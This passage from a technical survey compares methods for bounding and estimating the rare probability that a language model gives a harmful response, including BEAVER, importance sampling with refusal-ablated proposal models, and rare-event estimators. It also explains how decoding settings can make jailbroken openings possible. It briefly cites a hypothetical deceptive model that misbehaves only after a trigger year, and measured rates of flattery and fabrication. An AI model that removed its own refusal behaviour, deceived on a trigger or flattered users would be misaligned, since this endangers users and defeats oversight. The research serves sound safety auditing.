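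Nazeri and colleagues ran seven experiments on Phi-4 and two Llama models, each with one prompt and several decoding settings. Their judges were mostly short word lists. The budget for each setting was 1,000 tokens, enough for only about 11 to 95 ordinary samples. The search also has to compute the internal state of each new branch to score it, so it probably used several times more computation than the token count reflects.

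In the two main experiments, the search returned lower bounds from about 4 × 10^-34 to 6 × 10^-7, except in two settings, where it found nothing and returned zero. The other five experiments widened this range to 8 × 10^-40 through 1.3 × 10^-6. Sampling with the same token budget gave a lower limit of zero in nearly every case.

The highest of these bounds could matter in practice. If a million people sent that prompt, at least one of them would probably get a response that the judge flags. A bound of 10^-34 doesn't imply this, since even a billion draws per second since the Big Bang would total only about 4 × 10^26. It does prove that the harm probability isn't zero, but without a cut-off that is true of practically any prompt, because the model gives every token some probability. The bounds are a little more informative here because the decoding rule allowed only 10 or 20 tokens at each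 step, so they show that some flagged response is possible even with the cut-off.

A tiny lower bound also doesn't show that harm is rare. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked for ways to commit a robbery, the judge flagged 8.6% of ordinary samples at temperature 1 with k = 10. Sampling gave a lower limit of 2.4%, about six million times higher than the search's bound of 4 × 10^-9. For another request, at k = 20, the judge flagged 10% of the samples, while the search's bound was 6 × 10^-16. In both cases, the few harmful responses the search found accounted for almost none of the total probability of a harmful response.

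The search is more useful for finding rare ways a model can produce a harmful response. In one experiment, it found an odd opening token that leads to harmful answers. The token is consistently among the model's ten most likely, but its probability is low enough that a few dozen samples would be unlikely to include it.

### Keeping count of the unexplored branches

To get an upper bound as well, an auditor has to account for the branches the search hasn't followed. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes an earlier program, LLMCHECKER, that comes close to doing this. It builds a shortened response tree and passes it to a model checker, a program that computes the exact probability that a system reaches a given state. At each step, LLMCHECKER keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total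 or it reaches a maximum number of tokens, and groups the rest into a single dead end.

Most of the trees were only five tokens deep, but they could still be large. For Mistral-7B, with a share of 80% and a maximum of 15 tokens per step, the tree had about 260,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. LLMCHECKER calculated a 3.65% probability that the model would complete a sentence about a winning player with text that leaned towards male terms. That figure is exact for the shortened tree but only a lower bound for the model itself, because the dead ends could contain more such text. If every step kept exactly 80% of the probability, only 0.8^5, or 33%, would remain after five steps, leaving 67% unexamined.

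*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) includes this unexamined probability in its bounds. The figures below are from a version revised in November 2026. BEAVER stores the part of the response tree it has built so far in a "token trie", whose end points form its frontier. Some of these are complete responses that the judge has classified as harmless or harmful, and the rest are unresolved. At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable unresolved end point. If it is a complete response, the judge classifies it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs one forward pass and adds a branch for each possible next token.

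Every response the model could give is either a classified end point or passes through exactly one unresolved end point. As long as the model always stops eventually, which a length limit guarantees, the probabilities of the end points sum to 1. This gives two bounds:

confirmed harmless ≤ probability of a harmless response ≤ 1 − confirmed harmful

The lower bound on the probability of a harmful response is the total probability of the outputs confirmed harmful. The upper bound adds all the unresolved probability.

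As an example, take a model that opens with "Sorry" with probability 0.90, with "Sure" with probability 0.08, and with some other token with probability 0.02. After "Sorry", the response ends at once with probability 0.95, and the judge calls it harmless. After "Sure", it ends at once with probability 0.5, and the judge calls it harmful. Three forward passes give these bounds on the probability of a harmless response:

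| Forward pass | Branch expanded | Newly classified | Lower bound | Upper bound | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prompt | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | "Sorry" | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 harmless | 0.855 | 1 | 0.145 |
| 3 | "Sure" | 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 harmful | 0.855 | 0.96 | 0.105 |

The unresolved 0.105 consists of 0.045 from longer responses that begin with "Sorry", 0.04 from longer ones that begin with "Sure", and 0.02 from the other openings. The probability of a harmless response is therefore between 0.855 and 0.96, and that of a harmful response is between 0.04 and 0.145. The auditor can stop at any point, because further passes can only narrow the range.

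BEAVER also saves computation by discarding very improbable branches. Unlike BOA, it keeps a running total of the discarded probability and treats it as unresolved for the rest of the search. Discarding branches therefore widens the range, but the true probability still lies within it.

### What "optimal" means here

The bounds hold whatever order the search follows, but the order affects how quickly they narrow. Suresh and colleagues prove that, when each forward pass expands one branch, always choosing the most probable unresolved branch keeps the largest remaining branch probability as low as possible after any number of passes. BEAVER therefore needs the fewest possible passes to ensure that no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε.

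The proof relies on the fact that a partial response never becomes more probable as it gets longer. A partial response with a probability above ε can therefore be reached only through others above ε, and any search has to expand every partial response above ε to meet the tolerance. BEAVER expands only these. The model, the prompt and the decoding rule therefore determine the number of passes, and a better search order can't reduce it.

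But this tolerance limits the size of each unresolved branch, while the width of the range depends on their total size. In a toy example from Suresh and colleagues, BEAVER reaches a tolerance of 0.08 in eight passes, yet 0.33 of the probability is still unresolved because it is spread over many small branches.

Expanding the most probable branch also may not narrow the range the most. Suppose one branch has a probability of 0.3 and splits into thousands of continuations, while another has a probability of 0.2 and will almost certainly end at the next token. With a single pass left, expanding the second branch would narrow the range by nearly 0.2. BEAVER would expand the first because it is more probable, and the range would barely narrow.

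Suresh and colleagues compared BEAVER's usual search order with two alternatives. One picks branches at random in proportion to their probability, and the other favours parts of the tree where the search has already found violations. On a secure-coding task with Qwen3-4B, BEAVER proved that 54 of 300 prompts met the safety threshold using its usual order, compared with 65 and 73 using the alternatives. The alternatives used 30% to 40% more forward passes, which may account for some or all of their advantage. Either way, the order that needed the fewest forward passes to reach the tolerance did not settle the most prompts.

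### What BEAVER settled

The main experiments tested five models, with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, on three tasks with 300 prompts each. The prompts came with adversarial instructions designed to bring out violations.

| Task | What the judge flags | Response limit | Budget in forward passes | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | An email address from the Enron archive | 16 tokens | 500 | 0.01 |
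| Secure code | Code that matches known insecure patterns | 32 tokens | 2,500 | 0.001 |
| Toxicity | Text that a classifier scores at 0.5 or more | 32 tokens | 2,500 | 0.001 |

BEAVER calls a prompt risky if it can prove that less than 90% of the model's responses are harmless, and safe if it can prove that more than 90% are. All other prompts remain open. The "Sorry" example would be open because its range, 0.855 to 0.96, includes 0.9.

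Suresh and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples complete responses. Unlike the Clopper-Pearson method, this verifier looks up the exact probability of each new response and adds it to the harmless or the harmful total. Its bounds are as sound as BEAVER's, but it wastes passes by drawing the same likely responses repeatedly. It also generates each response to the end, even when the judge could have flagged it after a few tokens.

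On the privacy task, the two methods gave almost the same results, and each model was risky on about half of the prompts. BEAVER needed 15 to 26 passes per prompt, while the sampling verifier needed 236 to 264. Email addresses are short and the models assigned higher probability to a few of them, so BEAVER could quickly resolve nearly all of the probability. The average gap between its bounds was at most 0.043.

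The results on the other tasks were more mixed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on toxicity, BEAVER proved that 93 prompts were risky, while the sampling verifier proved this for only 4, despite using about four times as many passes. Their counts of safe prompts were similar, at 74 and 64. On secure code, the two methods found nearly the same number of risky prompts (97 and 95), but BEAVER proved that 57 prompts were safe, compared with 29 for the sampling verifier.

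Suresh and colleagues also reimplemented the method from Nazeri and colleagues and tested it on the first 50 prompts of two tasks. Its budget for each prompt was the number of passes BEAVER had used, but it went over budget because it also runs the model on new branches to score them. The table shows how many prompts were risky, safe and open.

| Task and model | BEAVER | Sampling verifier | Nazeri and colleagues |
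|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, Qwen3-4B | 19 / 10 / 21 | 17 / 5 / 28 | 12 / 0 / 38 |
| Secure code, Gemma-3-12B | 18 / 11 / 21 | 17 / 9 / 24 | 13 / 0 / 37 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 8 / 22 / 20 | 2 / 20 / 28 | 6 / 0 / 44 |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B | 47 / 0 / 3 | 8 / 0 / 42 | 20 / 0 / 30 |

The last column has no safe prompts because that method gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm. On toxicity, it was better than the sampling verifier at finding risky prompts, so the guide seems to help there, but following the most probable branches worked even better.

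This comparison doesn't test the method on the problem Nazeri and colleagues designed it for. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, BEAVER's bounds show that at least 70% of the responses are toxic on average. Searching the most probable branches first finds harm quickly when it is that common, but leads to refusals when safety training has made the harmful openings very unlikely. Guiding the search toward harm should help more in that second case.

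### How far the guarantee reaches

A prompt that BEAVER classifies as safe can still have a harm probability of almost 10%. If a million people sent it, nearly 100,000 could get a harmful response. Suresh and colleagues use this 10% threshold to sort prompts under attack, and it is far too loose to certify a product that many people use.

Even at this threshold, BEAVER left 143 of the 300 secure-code prompts and 104 of the 300 toxicity prompts unresolved for Qwen3-4B. On the toxicity prompts, the model's average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a harmless response were 0.684 and 0.908, so the average probability of a harmful response could be anywhere from 9.2% to 31.6%.

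Proving safety is much harder than proving risk. A search can show that the harm probability exceeds 10% by finding just over 10% of the probability in harmful responses. To show that it is below 10%, the search has to classify more than 90% of the probability as harmless, including every common wording of a refusal. The imbalance grows as the threshold falls. At a threshold of one in 10,000, a single harmful response with a probability of 2 × 10^-4 proves that the prompt exceeds it, while proving that the prompt doesn't requires classifying at least 99.99% of the probability as harmless. Suresh and colleagues also had this problem with reasoning models, whose refusals were worded in so many ways that most of them remained unresolved.

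BEAVER is also a poor tool for finding rare harm. It expands the most probable partial responses first, so at a tolerance of 0.001 it stops long before it reaches a compliant opening with a probability of 10^-6. The opening's probability still counts towards the upper bound on harm, so the bounds remain correct, but the auditor never learns what comes after the opening.

Limits on response length restrict the guarantee further. On the secure-code and toxicity tasks, it covers only the first 32 tokens of an answer, or one or two sentences. Some of the harmful responses that Nazeri and colleagues found begin with several sentences of warnings before they comply, so a 32-token audit could classify them as harmless. The short limit makes sense for the secure-code task, where the insecure line normally comes first, but not for a chatbot that writes several paragraphs.

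The guarantee also depends on the probabilities the software returns, which can vary slightly between runs. When Suresh and colleagues repeated an audit of Qwen3-4B, 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts on each task changed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* finds that modern programs for running language models can give different outputs under different conditions, but that an auditor with the right information about the original run can reproduce its outputs exactly. Without that information, BEAVER's proof applies to the probabilities it received, which may differ slightly from the deployed system's.

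### What a limit of one in 10,000 would take

To prove that a prompt's harm probability is at most 10^-4, BEAVER would have to reduce the sum of the confirmed harmful probability and the unresolved probability to 10^-4. It could not do this in the main experiments because of how it discarded tokens. At each expansion, BEAVER kept at most 500 tokens and applied a top-p cut-off of 0.99. The cut-off alone can leave up to 1% of an expanded branch's probability permanently unresolved. If the full 1% is lost at the first token, the unresolved probability can never fall below 0.01, which is 100 times the target. In practice, the discarded probability averaged 0.024 on secure code and 0.018 on toxicity.

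An auditor could discard less probability. Over 32 tokens, the average amount discarded per token would have to stay below about 3 × 10^-6, which corresponds to a top-p cut-off of about 0.999997. But BEAVER would then have to store and follow far more branches.

Lowering the tolerance doesn't solve the problem either, as an experiment with Qwen3-4B shows. These are averages per prompt:

| Tolerance | Secure code: forward passes | Secure code: gap | Toxicity: forward passes | Toxicity: gap |
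|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 219 | 0.393 | 82 | 0.268 |
| 10^-3 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 561 | 0.224 |
| 10^-4 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 4,068 | 0.178 |

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance takes five to seven times as many passes but cuts the gap by only about 38% on secure code and about 20% on toxicity. Even at a tolerance of 10^-4, the average gap is more than 1,500 times too wide to prove a harm probability of 10^-4.

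If the secure-code trend continued, getting the average gap down to 10^-4 would take roughly 10^15 forward passes per prompt. At the average speed in the main secure-code experiments, about 240 passes per second, that would take around 100,000 years. This is a crude extrapolation from three points, and some prompts would be much easier than the average. A prompt that the model nearly always answers with the same short refusal might need only a few passes. Prompts with longer answers would generally be harder, because the probability is spread over more wordings.

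A narrower decoding rule makes the gap between the bounds much smaller. With a temperature of 0.7, a top-p cut-off of 0.8 and a top-k cut-off of 20, the average gap for Qwen3-4B fell to 0.011 on secure code and 0.036 on toxicity, with about 300 passes per prompt. Under greedy decoding there is only one response to check, so the gap is zero. However, these bounds are valid only for a system that uses the same decoding rule, and the gaps under the sampling rule are still at least 100 times as large as 10^-4.

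Sampling can establish the same limit with much less computation if the auditor accepts a small chance of error. About 37,000 samples with no harmful response are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the probability of harm is below 10^-4. For 32-token responses, that is at most 1.2 million generated tokens. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes about 145,000 samples, only four times as many. The auditor is likely to see no harmful response in that many samples only if the true probability is well below 10^-4. Outsiders can run this test on commercial models too.

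## How can rare harm be estimated when the tree is too large to search?

Even after drawing 37,000 samples and finding no harm, an auditor can't tell whether a prompt leads to harm once in 100,000 responses or once in a billion. Estimating the rate with a typical error of 10% requires about 100 harmful responses. If the harm probability is 10^-6, collecting that many takes around 100 million ordinary samples for a single prompt.

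### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling, an old statistical technique for rare events, reduces this cost by drawing the responses from a different model. The auditor takes the model under test (the target model) and makes a modified version (the proposal model) that gives harmful responses much more often. The auditor then draws k responses from the proposal model and computes

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

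Here p(x) is the probability of response x under the target model, q(x) is its probability under the proposal model, and h(x) is 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 if not. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the response's weight. If the proposal model gives some harmful answer 5,000 times as often as the target model does, each sample of that answer has a weight of 1/5,000.

Suppose a target model has just two harmful answers to a prompt:

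| Response | Target model | Proposal model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 8 × 10^-5 | 0.4 | 2 × 10^-4 |
| Harmful answer B | 2 × 10^-5 | 0.1 | 2 × 10^-4 |
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | Counts as 0 |

About 500 of 1,000 draws from the proposal model are harmful. Their weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 10^-4, the correct harm probability. The typical error is about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need ten million draws to be this accurate.

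The estimate is right on average only if the proposal model can produce every harmful response that the target model can. If the proposal model never gives answer B, the estimate settles at 8 × 10^-5 no matter how many samples the auditor draws, and the auditor can't tell from the samples that a harmful response is missing.

Language models give every token some probability unless the decoding rule has a cut-off, so this condition usually holds in theory. In practice, the estimate can still be badly wrong if the proposal model gives some harmful answer too rarely. Suppose it gives B with probability 10^-6. Then 99.9% of audits with 1,000 draws miss B and underestimate the harm by about 20%. The remaining 0.1% include B once, with a weight of 20, and estimate the harm at about 0.02, which is 200 times too high. The average over all audits is still exactly right. The usual shortfall is 20%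 because B makes up a fifth of the harm. If B made up 99%, the usual estimate would be a hundredth of the true value.

### Choosing the proposal model

The best proposal model would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the target model produces them. Every weight would then equal the harm probability, so a single draw would give it exactly. Building this model requires already knowing that probability, so Angell and colleagues look for the closest approximation in a family of modified models.

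They start by weakening the target model's internal signal for refusal, which requires access to the model's parameters but no further training. Three settings control the result. The first is how much to weaken the signal. Weakening it more produces more harm but also makes the responses less like the target model's own, so the weights vary more and the estimate gets noisier.

Another setting makes the proposal model switch back to the unmodified target model after a set number of tokens. Both models assign the same probabilities to later tokens, so those tokens leave the weight unchanged. This suits models whose safety training mainly affects the opening of a response, because the modification is needed only there. The last setting blends the two models' probabilities at every token, which limits the size of the weight. With an equal blend, each token can at most double the weight, so five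 blended tokens followed by a switch can't produce a weight above 32.

Angell and colleagues choose the settings by generating trial responses with random combinations of them and weighting the harmful responses as above. They then pick the combination that makes these weighted responses most probable. They do this once per target model, using 10% of the requests, and apply the chosen proposal model to all the requests. When they compared various strengths of the modification, the chosen proposal had the smallest error for every target model. But a kind of harm that never appeared in the trial responses can't influence the choice.

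### What the accuracy tests cover

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the same five models and 313 requests as in their repeated-sampling experiment. With 1,000 proposal samples per request, most estimates were close to the reference values from 10,000 ordinary samples. They estimate that the method is 10 to 20 times more efficient overall, and report that 500 samples can be enough for probabilities around 10^-4. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

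The comparison excludes every request for which the reference run found no harm, which leaves only about 56 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B. The exclusion also inflates the reference values near the bottom of the range. A request with a true harm probability of 10^-5 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful response in 10,000 samples. If it produces one, its reference value is 10^-4, ten times too high, and a correct estimate looks like an underestimate.

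So the tests support the method for probabilities down to about 10^-4, but some published estimates are far lower. For one request to Phi-4, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate is 5 × 10^-12. A reference run that produced no harmful responses gives an upper limit of about one in 2,700, which is more than 70 million times higher than the estimate. If the estimate is right, ordinary sampling would take about 200 billion responses to produce one harmful one.

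The samples behind such a low estimate could have missed a more likely kind of harmful answer. If Phi-4 had another kind of harmful answer to this request with a probability of 10^-6, and the proposal model gave it equally rarely, 1,000 samples would almost certainly miss it. The true harm probability would then be 200,000 times the estimate. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is 0.0. A model sampled without a cut-off can't have a harm probability of exactly zero, so the proposal model probably gave no harmful responses.

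*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shows that Angell's method can underestimate harm when the proposal model misses some of it. Liu and colleagues used the method to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces very toxic text. The estimate was 4.5 × 10^-5, close to the reference value of 4.4 × 10^-5. They then lowered the toxicity threshold for harm and reused the same samples. The reference value rose to 2.9 × 10^-4, but the estimate rose only to 1.2 × 10^-4, which is 58% too low. The proposal model had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted as harmful. An auditor who revises the definition of harm therefore needs a new proposal model as well as new verdicts from the judge.

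### Copying the promising responses

Liu and colleagues' own method needs no second model. It uses the target model to generate many partial responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to group those that seem likely to turn out similarly. The grouping is based on the model's internal states early on and the judge's score later. At each pause, the method copies responses in sparse groups, drops some in crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

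For example, 100 partial responses start with a weight of 0.01 each. At the first pause, 98 are refusing and 2 are complying. The program replaces them with 50 refusing responses that share a total weight of 0.98 and 50 complying ones that share a total weight of 0.02. If 10 of the complying responses turn out to be harmful, the estimate is 10 × 0.02/50 = 0.004.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average no matter how the program forms the groups, but bad groups make it useless in practice. On a story prompt with a harm probability of about 10^-5, 91% of runs with random groups returned zero. With good groups, the method needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision, a much smaller reduction than Angell and colleagues report for their method.

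They also compared the two methods on requests to Llama 3.1 8B from three categories of harm. These are averages over five runs of 1,024 samples:

| Category | Reference | Angell and colleagues' method | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

Angell's method did worse each time, but this was a poor test of it. The proposal model gave harmful responses in 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of its samples. In two of the three categories, it was harmful less often than the target model, and such a proposal offers no advantage. The harm was also too common for either method to help much. By the usual formula for sampling error, five ordinary runs of the same size would have typical errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, compared with 14%, 16% and 26% for Liu's method.

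### Editing one response many times

Another way to reach rare responses is to start with an ordinary one and change it repeatedly. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), a program cuts the current response at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and then keeps or rejects the new version. It always keeps a version that scores higher on the property of interest. It sometimes keeps one that scores lower, but less often the larger the drop. If the bias towards high scores has strength b, the program accepts a drop of d points with probability e^(−bd), so at b = 1 it accepts a two-point drop about 14% of the time.

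This procedure is a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. If it runs long enough, it visits each response in proportion to the response's probability multiplied by a known function of its score. Dorman and colleagues run the chain at several bias strengths and combine the results to remove the bias and recover the original probabilities.

Dorman and colleagues tested this on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using a fixed opening and 100-token continuations. They measured how hard the text was to read and how probable it was under the model, but not how harmful it was. For each measure, they generated about 400 million tokens with the chains and compared the results with 4.2 million ordinary samples, a similar number of tokens. The chains reached outcomes that were orders of magnitude rarer and gave much narrower error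 ranges for rare outcomes. Some estimates for the rarest outcomes still changed by nearly 100% when the chains ran twice as long, so they trust those estimates only to the right order of magnitude.

The chains also produced examples that the researchers could inspect. Many of the least readable continuations repeated a syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned some of them a fairly high probability even though nothing like them appears in its training data.

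Harm is harder to use as a score than readability because nearly every response to a harmful request scores zero. A chain moving between refusals therefore has no differences in score to guide it. Dorman and colleagues say such cases need a substitute score that rises smoothly as a response gets closer to the harmful behaviour.

Even a perfect score wouldn't help with the kind of rarity that safety training tends to create. Both the chain and Liu's method draw every token from the target model. They work well when a rare outcome takes several moderately unlikely steps, because they can save the progress made at each step. But if compliance depends on one opening token with a probability of 10^-6, there is no partial progress to save, and the program still needs about a million attempts at that token. Importance sampling can make the token common in a single step.

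### Extrapolating from models in between

Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe model, but they don't weight its responses. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026), they blend Qwen 3 4B with a version that has its refusal signal removed. They blend the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities:

blended logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × less safe logits

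At α = 0 the blend is the less safe model, and at α = 1 it is the original. The researchers measure how often the blend complies with a request at values of α where compliance is common enough to count. When compliance is below 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, so they extend the line to α = 1. For instance, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, it falls tenfold with each 0.1 increase in α, so the predicted rate for the original model is 10^-5.

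The straight line is an empirical finding, but it must appear in a simple case. If compliance depends on one choice between a complying token and a refusing token, blending the logits makes the log-odds of compliance change linearly with α. When the probability of compliance is small, its logarithm nearly equals the log-odds, so it is also nearly linear in α.

The line can underestimate harm when there are two routes to it. Suppose the first route follows the example above, while the second has a probability of 10^-4 at every value of α. The second route barely affects the measurements at α = 0.6 and 0.7, where the first is at least a hundred times more common. At α = 1, the second route accounts for nearly all the harm, and the true rate is 11 times the prediction. Extrapolation also magnifies small measurement errors. If the auditor measured 2% instead of 1% at α = 0.7, the prediction would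 be 16 times higher.

The 30-fold saving in the title is for ranking requests, which is easier than estimating the rate because a method can rank requests perfectly even if every probability it gives is wrong by a factor of 100. Pernice and Aranguri took requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, that the model had refused in all of 100 samples. They split these into requests the model complied with at least once in 100,000 samples and requests it never complied with, then tested how well each method ranked the first group above the second. Extrapolation ranked them as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses.

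Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test, but the proposal was the version without a refusal signal. It lacked the adjustable strength, the switch back to the target model and the blending that Angell and colleagues use to reduce the noise. The result doesn't show that extrapolation would beat their tuned version.

### When the prompt is random instead

A separate line of research has a similar name and uses some of the same mathematics, but it studies random inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate the probability that a prompt drawn at random from a specified distribution makes the model output a particular token. They use greedy decoding, so each prompt has exactly one output. Angell and colleagues instead fix the prompt and sample the response at random. A model could be perfectly safe by the first measure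 because it refuses every prompt in the distribution under greedy decoding, yet it might still comply with each of those prompts once in 1,000 samples.

Wu and Hilton tested four estimation methods on models with one to four layers, using target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They limited each method to the computation of about 65,000 forward passes, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once. For reference values, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion random prompts. Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for prompts that produce the target token. The other two, called activation extrapolation, fitted a distribution to the model's internal states or logits and calculated how often the model would output the target token. Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation.

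This disappointed the team's own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, which had hoped for more from methods that use a model's internals. In the online discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, someone who works on the centre's agenda calls it a negative but inconclusive result for that agenda. The centre still sees a need for such methods because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the rare output. The centre's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

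The ranking of the methods depends partly on how researchers score a zero. Wu and Hilton used a loss that becomes infinite when an estimate is zero, and their importance sampling methods often returned zero. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known reference values before scoring them. An auditor in the field has no such values. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that needs no adjustment:

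loss = ∫ |t − true value| × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken between the estimate and the true value

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The exponent α, which is unrelated to the α used for blending, sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low is penalized about as much as one ten times too high. At α = 2, with ε close to zero, the low estimate is penalized almost five times as much.

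They also introduce a new estimator based on adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of 10^-8 is the product of eight steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The estimator starts with a population of simulated internal states and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. It discards the states that score below a cutoff, copies the rest, and randomly varies the copies while keeping their scores above the cutoff. It then repeats this with a higher cutoff until the target token is the top choice. The estimate is the product of the fractions of states kept in each round.

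On Wu and Hilton's test, the new estimator was the most accurate for the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, and roughly tied for first on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the better of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods scored best because it tends to overestimate, which may be the preferable error in a safety audit. A weakness of the new estimator is that its simulated states come from a fitted distribution and may not correspond to any real prompt. The reference values are also unreliable at the bottom of the range, because a target with a probability of 10^-9 turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

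### Precision without proof

For a fixed prompt, an estimate can be useful when sound bounds are too far apart to help, as BEAVER's are. Importance sampling can estimate a probability of 10^-4 from 500 full responses. Such an estimate is precise enough to compare two versions of a model or to decide which of several hundred requests need attention first.

Importance sampling does not give the auditor a better upper limit on the probability of harm. Suppose the auditor takes the cautious approach of drawing half of 10,000 responses from the target model and half from a less safe one, which guarantees that no weight exceeds 2. If none of the responses is harmful, the 95% upper limit is 2 × 3.7/10,000, or about one in 1,350. That is twice the limit from 10,000 ordinary samples, because only the 5,000 responses from the target model count as evidence about harm that the less safe model might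 miss. A tighter limit would require proof that the proposal model covers every kind of harm, which sampling cannot provide.

The auditor can still get a sound lower bound from the same samples by adding up the probability of each distinct witness under the target model. This bound will usually be far below the estimate, because the estimate also reflects the many similar responses that the auditor didn't draw.

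High estimates are therefore much easier to trust than low ones. If the estimate for a request is 10^-3, a few thousand ordinary samples will probably include a harmful response, and Angell and colleagues confirmed some of their highest estimates this way. An estimate of 10^-12 would take too many ordinary samples to confirm, and if it is badly wrong, it is most likely too low.

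## How do sampling settings and forced formats change which responses can occur?

Each search, bound and estimate described so far applies to one decoding rule. A different rule can make a harmful response impossible or many times more likely, even with the same model and prompt.

### One harmful opening under six rules

In this example, a model responds to a harmful request with a toy vocabulary of five tokens. "I", "Sorry" and "As" lead to refusals, while "Sure" and "Here" lead to harmful answers. The first row of the table shows the model's own probabilities for the first token. The other rows show the probabilities after applying the temperature and then any cut-off.

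| Decoding rule | "I" | "Sorry" | "As" | "Sure" | "Here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 4 | 0.862 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.6, no cut-off | 0.969 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0.00004 |
| Temperature 0.6, top-p with p = 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
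| Temperature 2, top-k with k = 4 | 0.616 | 0.210 | 0.115 | 0.059 | 0 |

Responses can't open with "Sure" at temperature 0.6 with top-p = 0.9, the default settings for the Llama models in BOA's tests. At temperature 2 with top-k = 4, about 6% of responses open with it.

Top-p keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated on a few of them, so almost no alternatives remain when the model strongly favors a refusal. Top-k always keeps k tokens, even if one of them has a probability of one in a billion. Temperature by itself never removes a token, so under top-k alone it changes how likely each response is but not which responses can occur. Under top-p, it can also change which responses can occur, because a higher temperature spreads the probability out and more tokens are then needed to reach the cut-off.

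The order in which a program applies the temperature and the cut-off also affects which responses can occur. At temperature 2 with p = 0.95, applying the temperature first keeps four of the five tokens and gives "Sure" a probability of 6%, while applying the cut-off first keeps only "I" and "Sorry", so "Sure" is impossible. Google's *Content generation parameters* describes applying the cut-off first. An audit report that lists only the temperature and p therefore doesn't fully specify the decoding rule.

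### BOA under different settings

Lin and colleagues also used BOA to compare decoding rules on Llama 3.1 8B. They tried top-p with p at 0.8 and 0.9, top-k with k at 5, 10 and 20, and temperatures of 0.6 and 1. BOA found a witness for more than 90% of the 128 prompts under every top-k setting, compared with 24.2% under the default.

The gap is large partly because BOA's look-ahead gives each eligible token an equal chance early in the response. If top-p leaves only one or two eligible tokens, most continuations are refusals. With top-k at k = 5, there can be four alternatives to the most likely token, so up to four in five continuations depart from the usual refusal at the first token.

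The 90% figure shows that harmful responses can occur under top-k, not that users would often see them. In the table, "Sure" has the same probability, 0.008, with k = 4 as with no cut-off. BOA's threshold also depends on the sampling rule, because it is defined as a fraction of the probability of a typical response. A rule that allows more tokens makes typical responses less probable, so the same ε admits rarer responses.

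For 30 of the 128 prompts, BOA found nothing under the default settings but succeeded under every alternative. Lin and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) that safety training may overfit to the default decoding rule. If it does, a developer who trains and tests with the same settings would keep getting a result that doesn't hold under other settings.

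The evidence for overfitting is weak, though. BOA exhausted the tree for only eight prompts under the default, so at least 22 of the 30 searches ran out of time, and a longer search might have found something. The pattern could also arise without overfitting, since all six rows of the table come from a single set of probabilities and the harmful opening still ranges from impossible to fairly common. A better test would be to train copies of a model under different decoding rules and check whether each copy is safest under the rule it was trained with.

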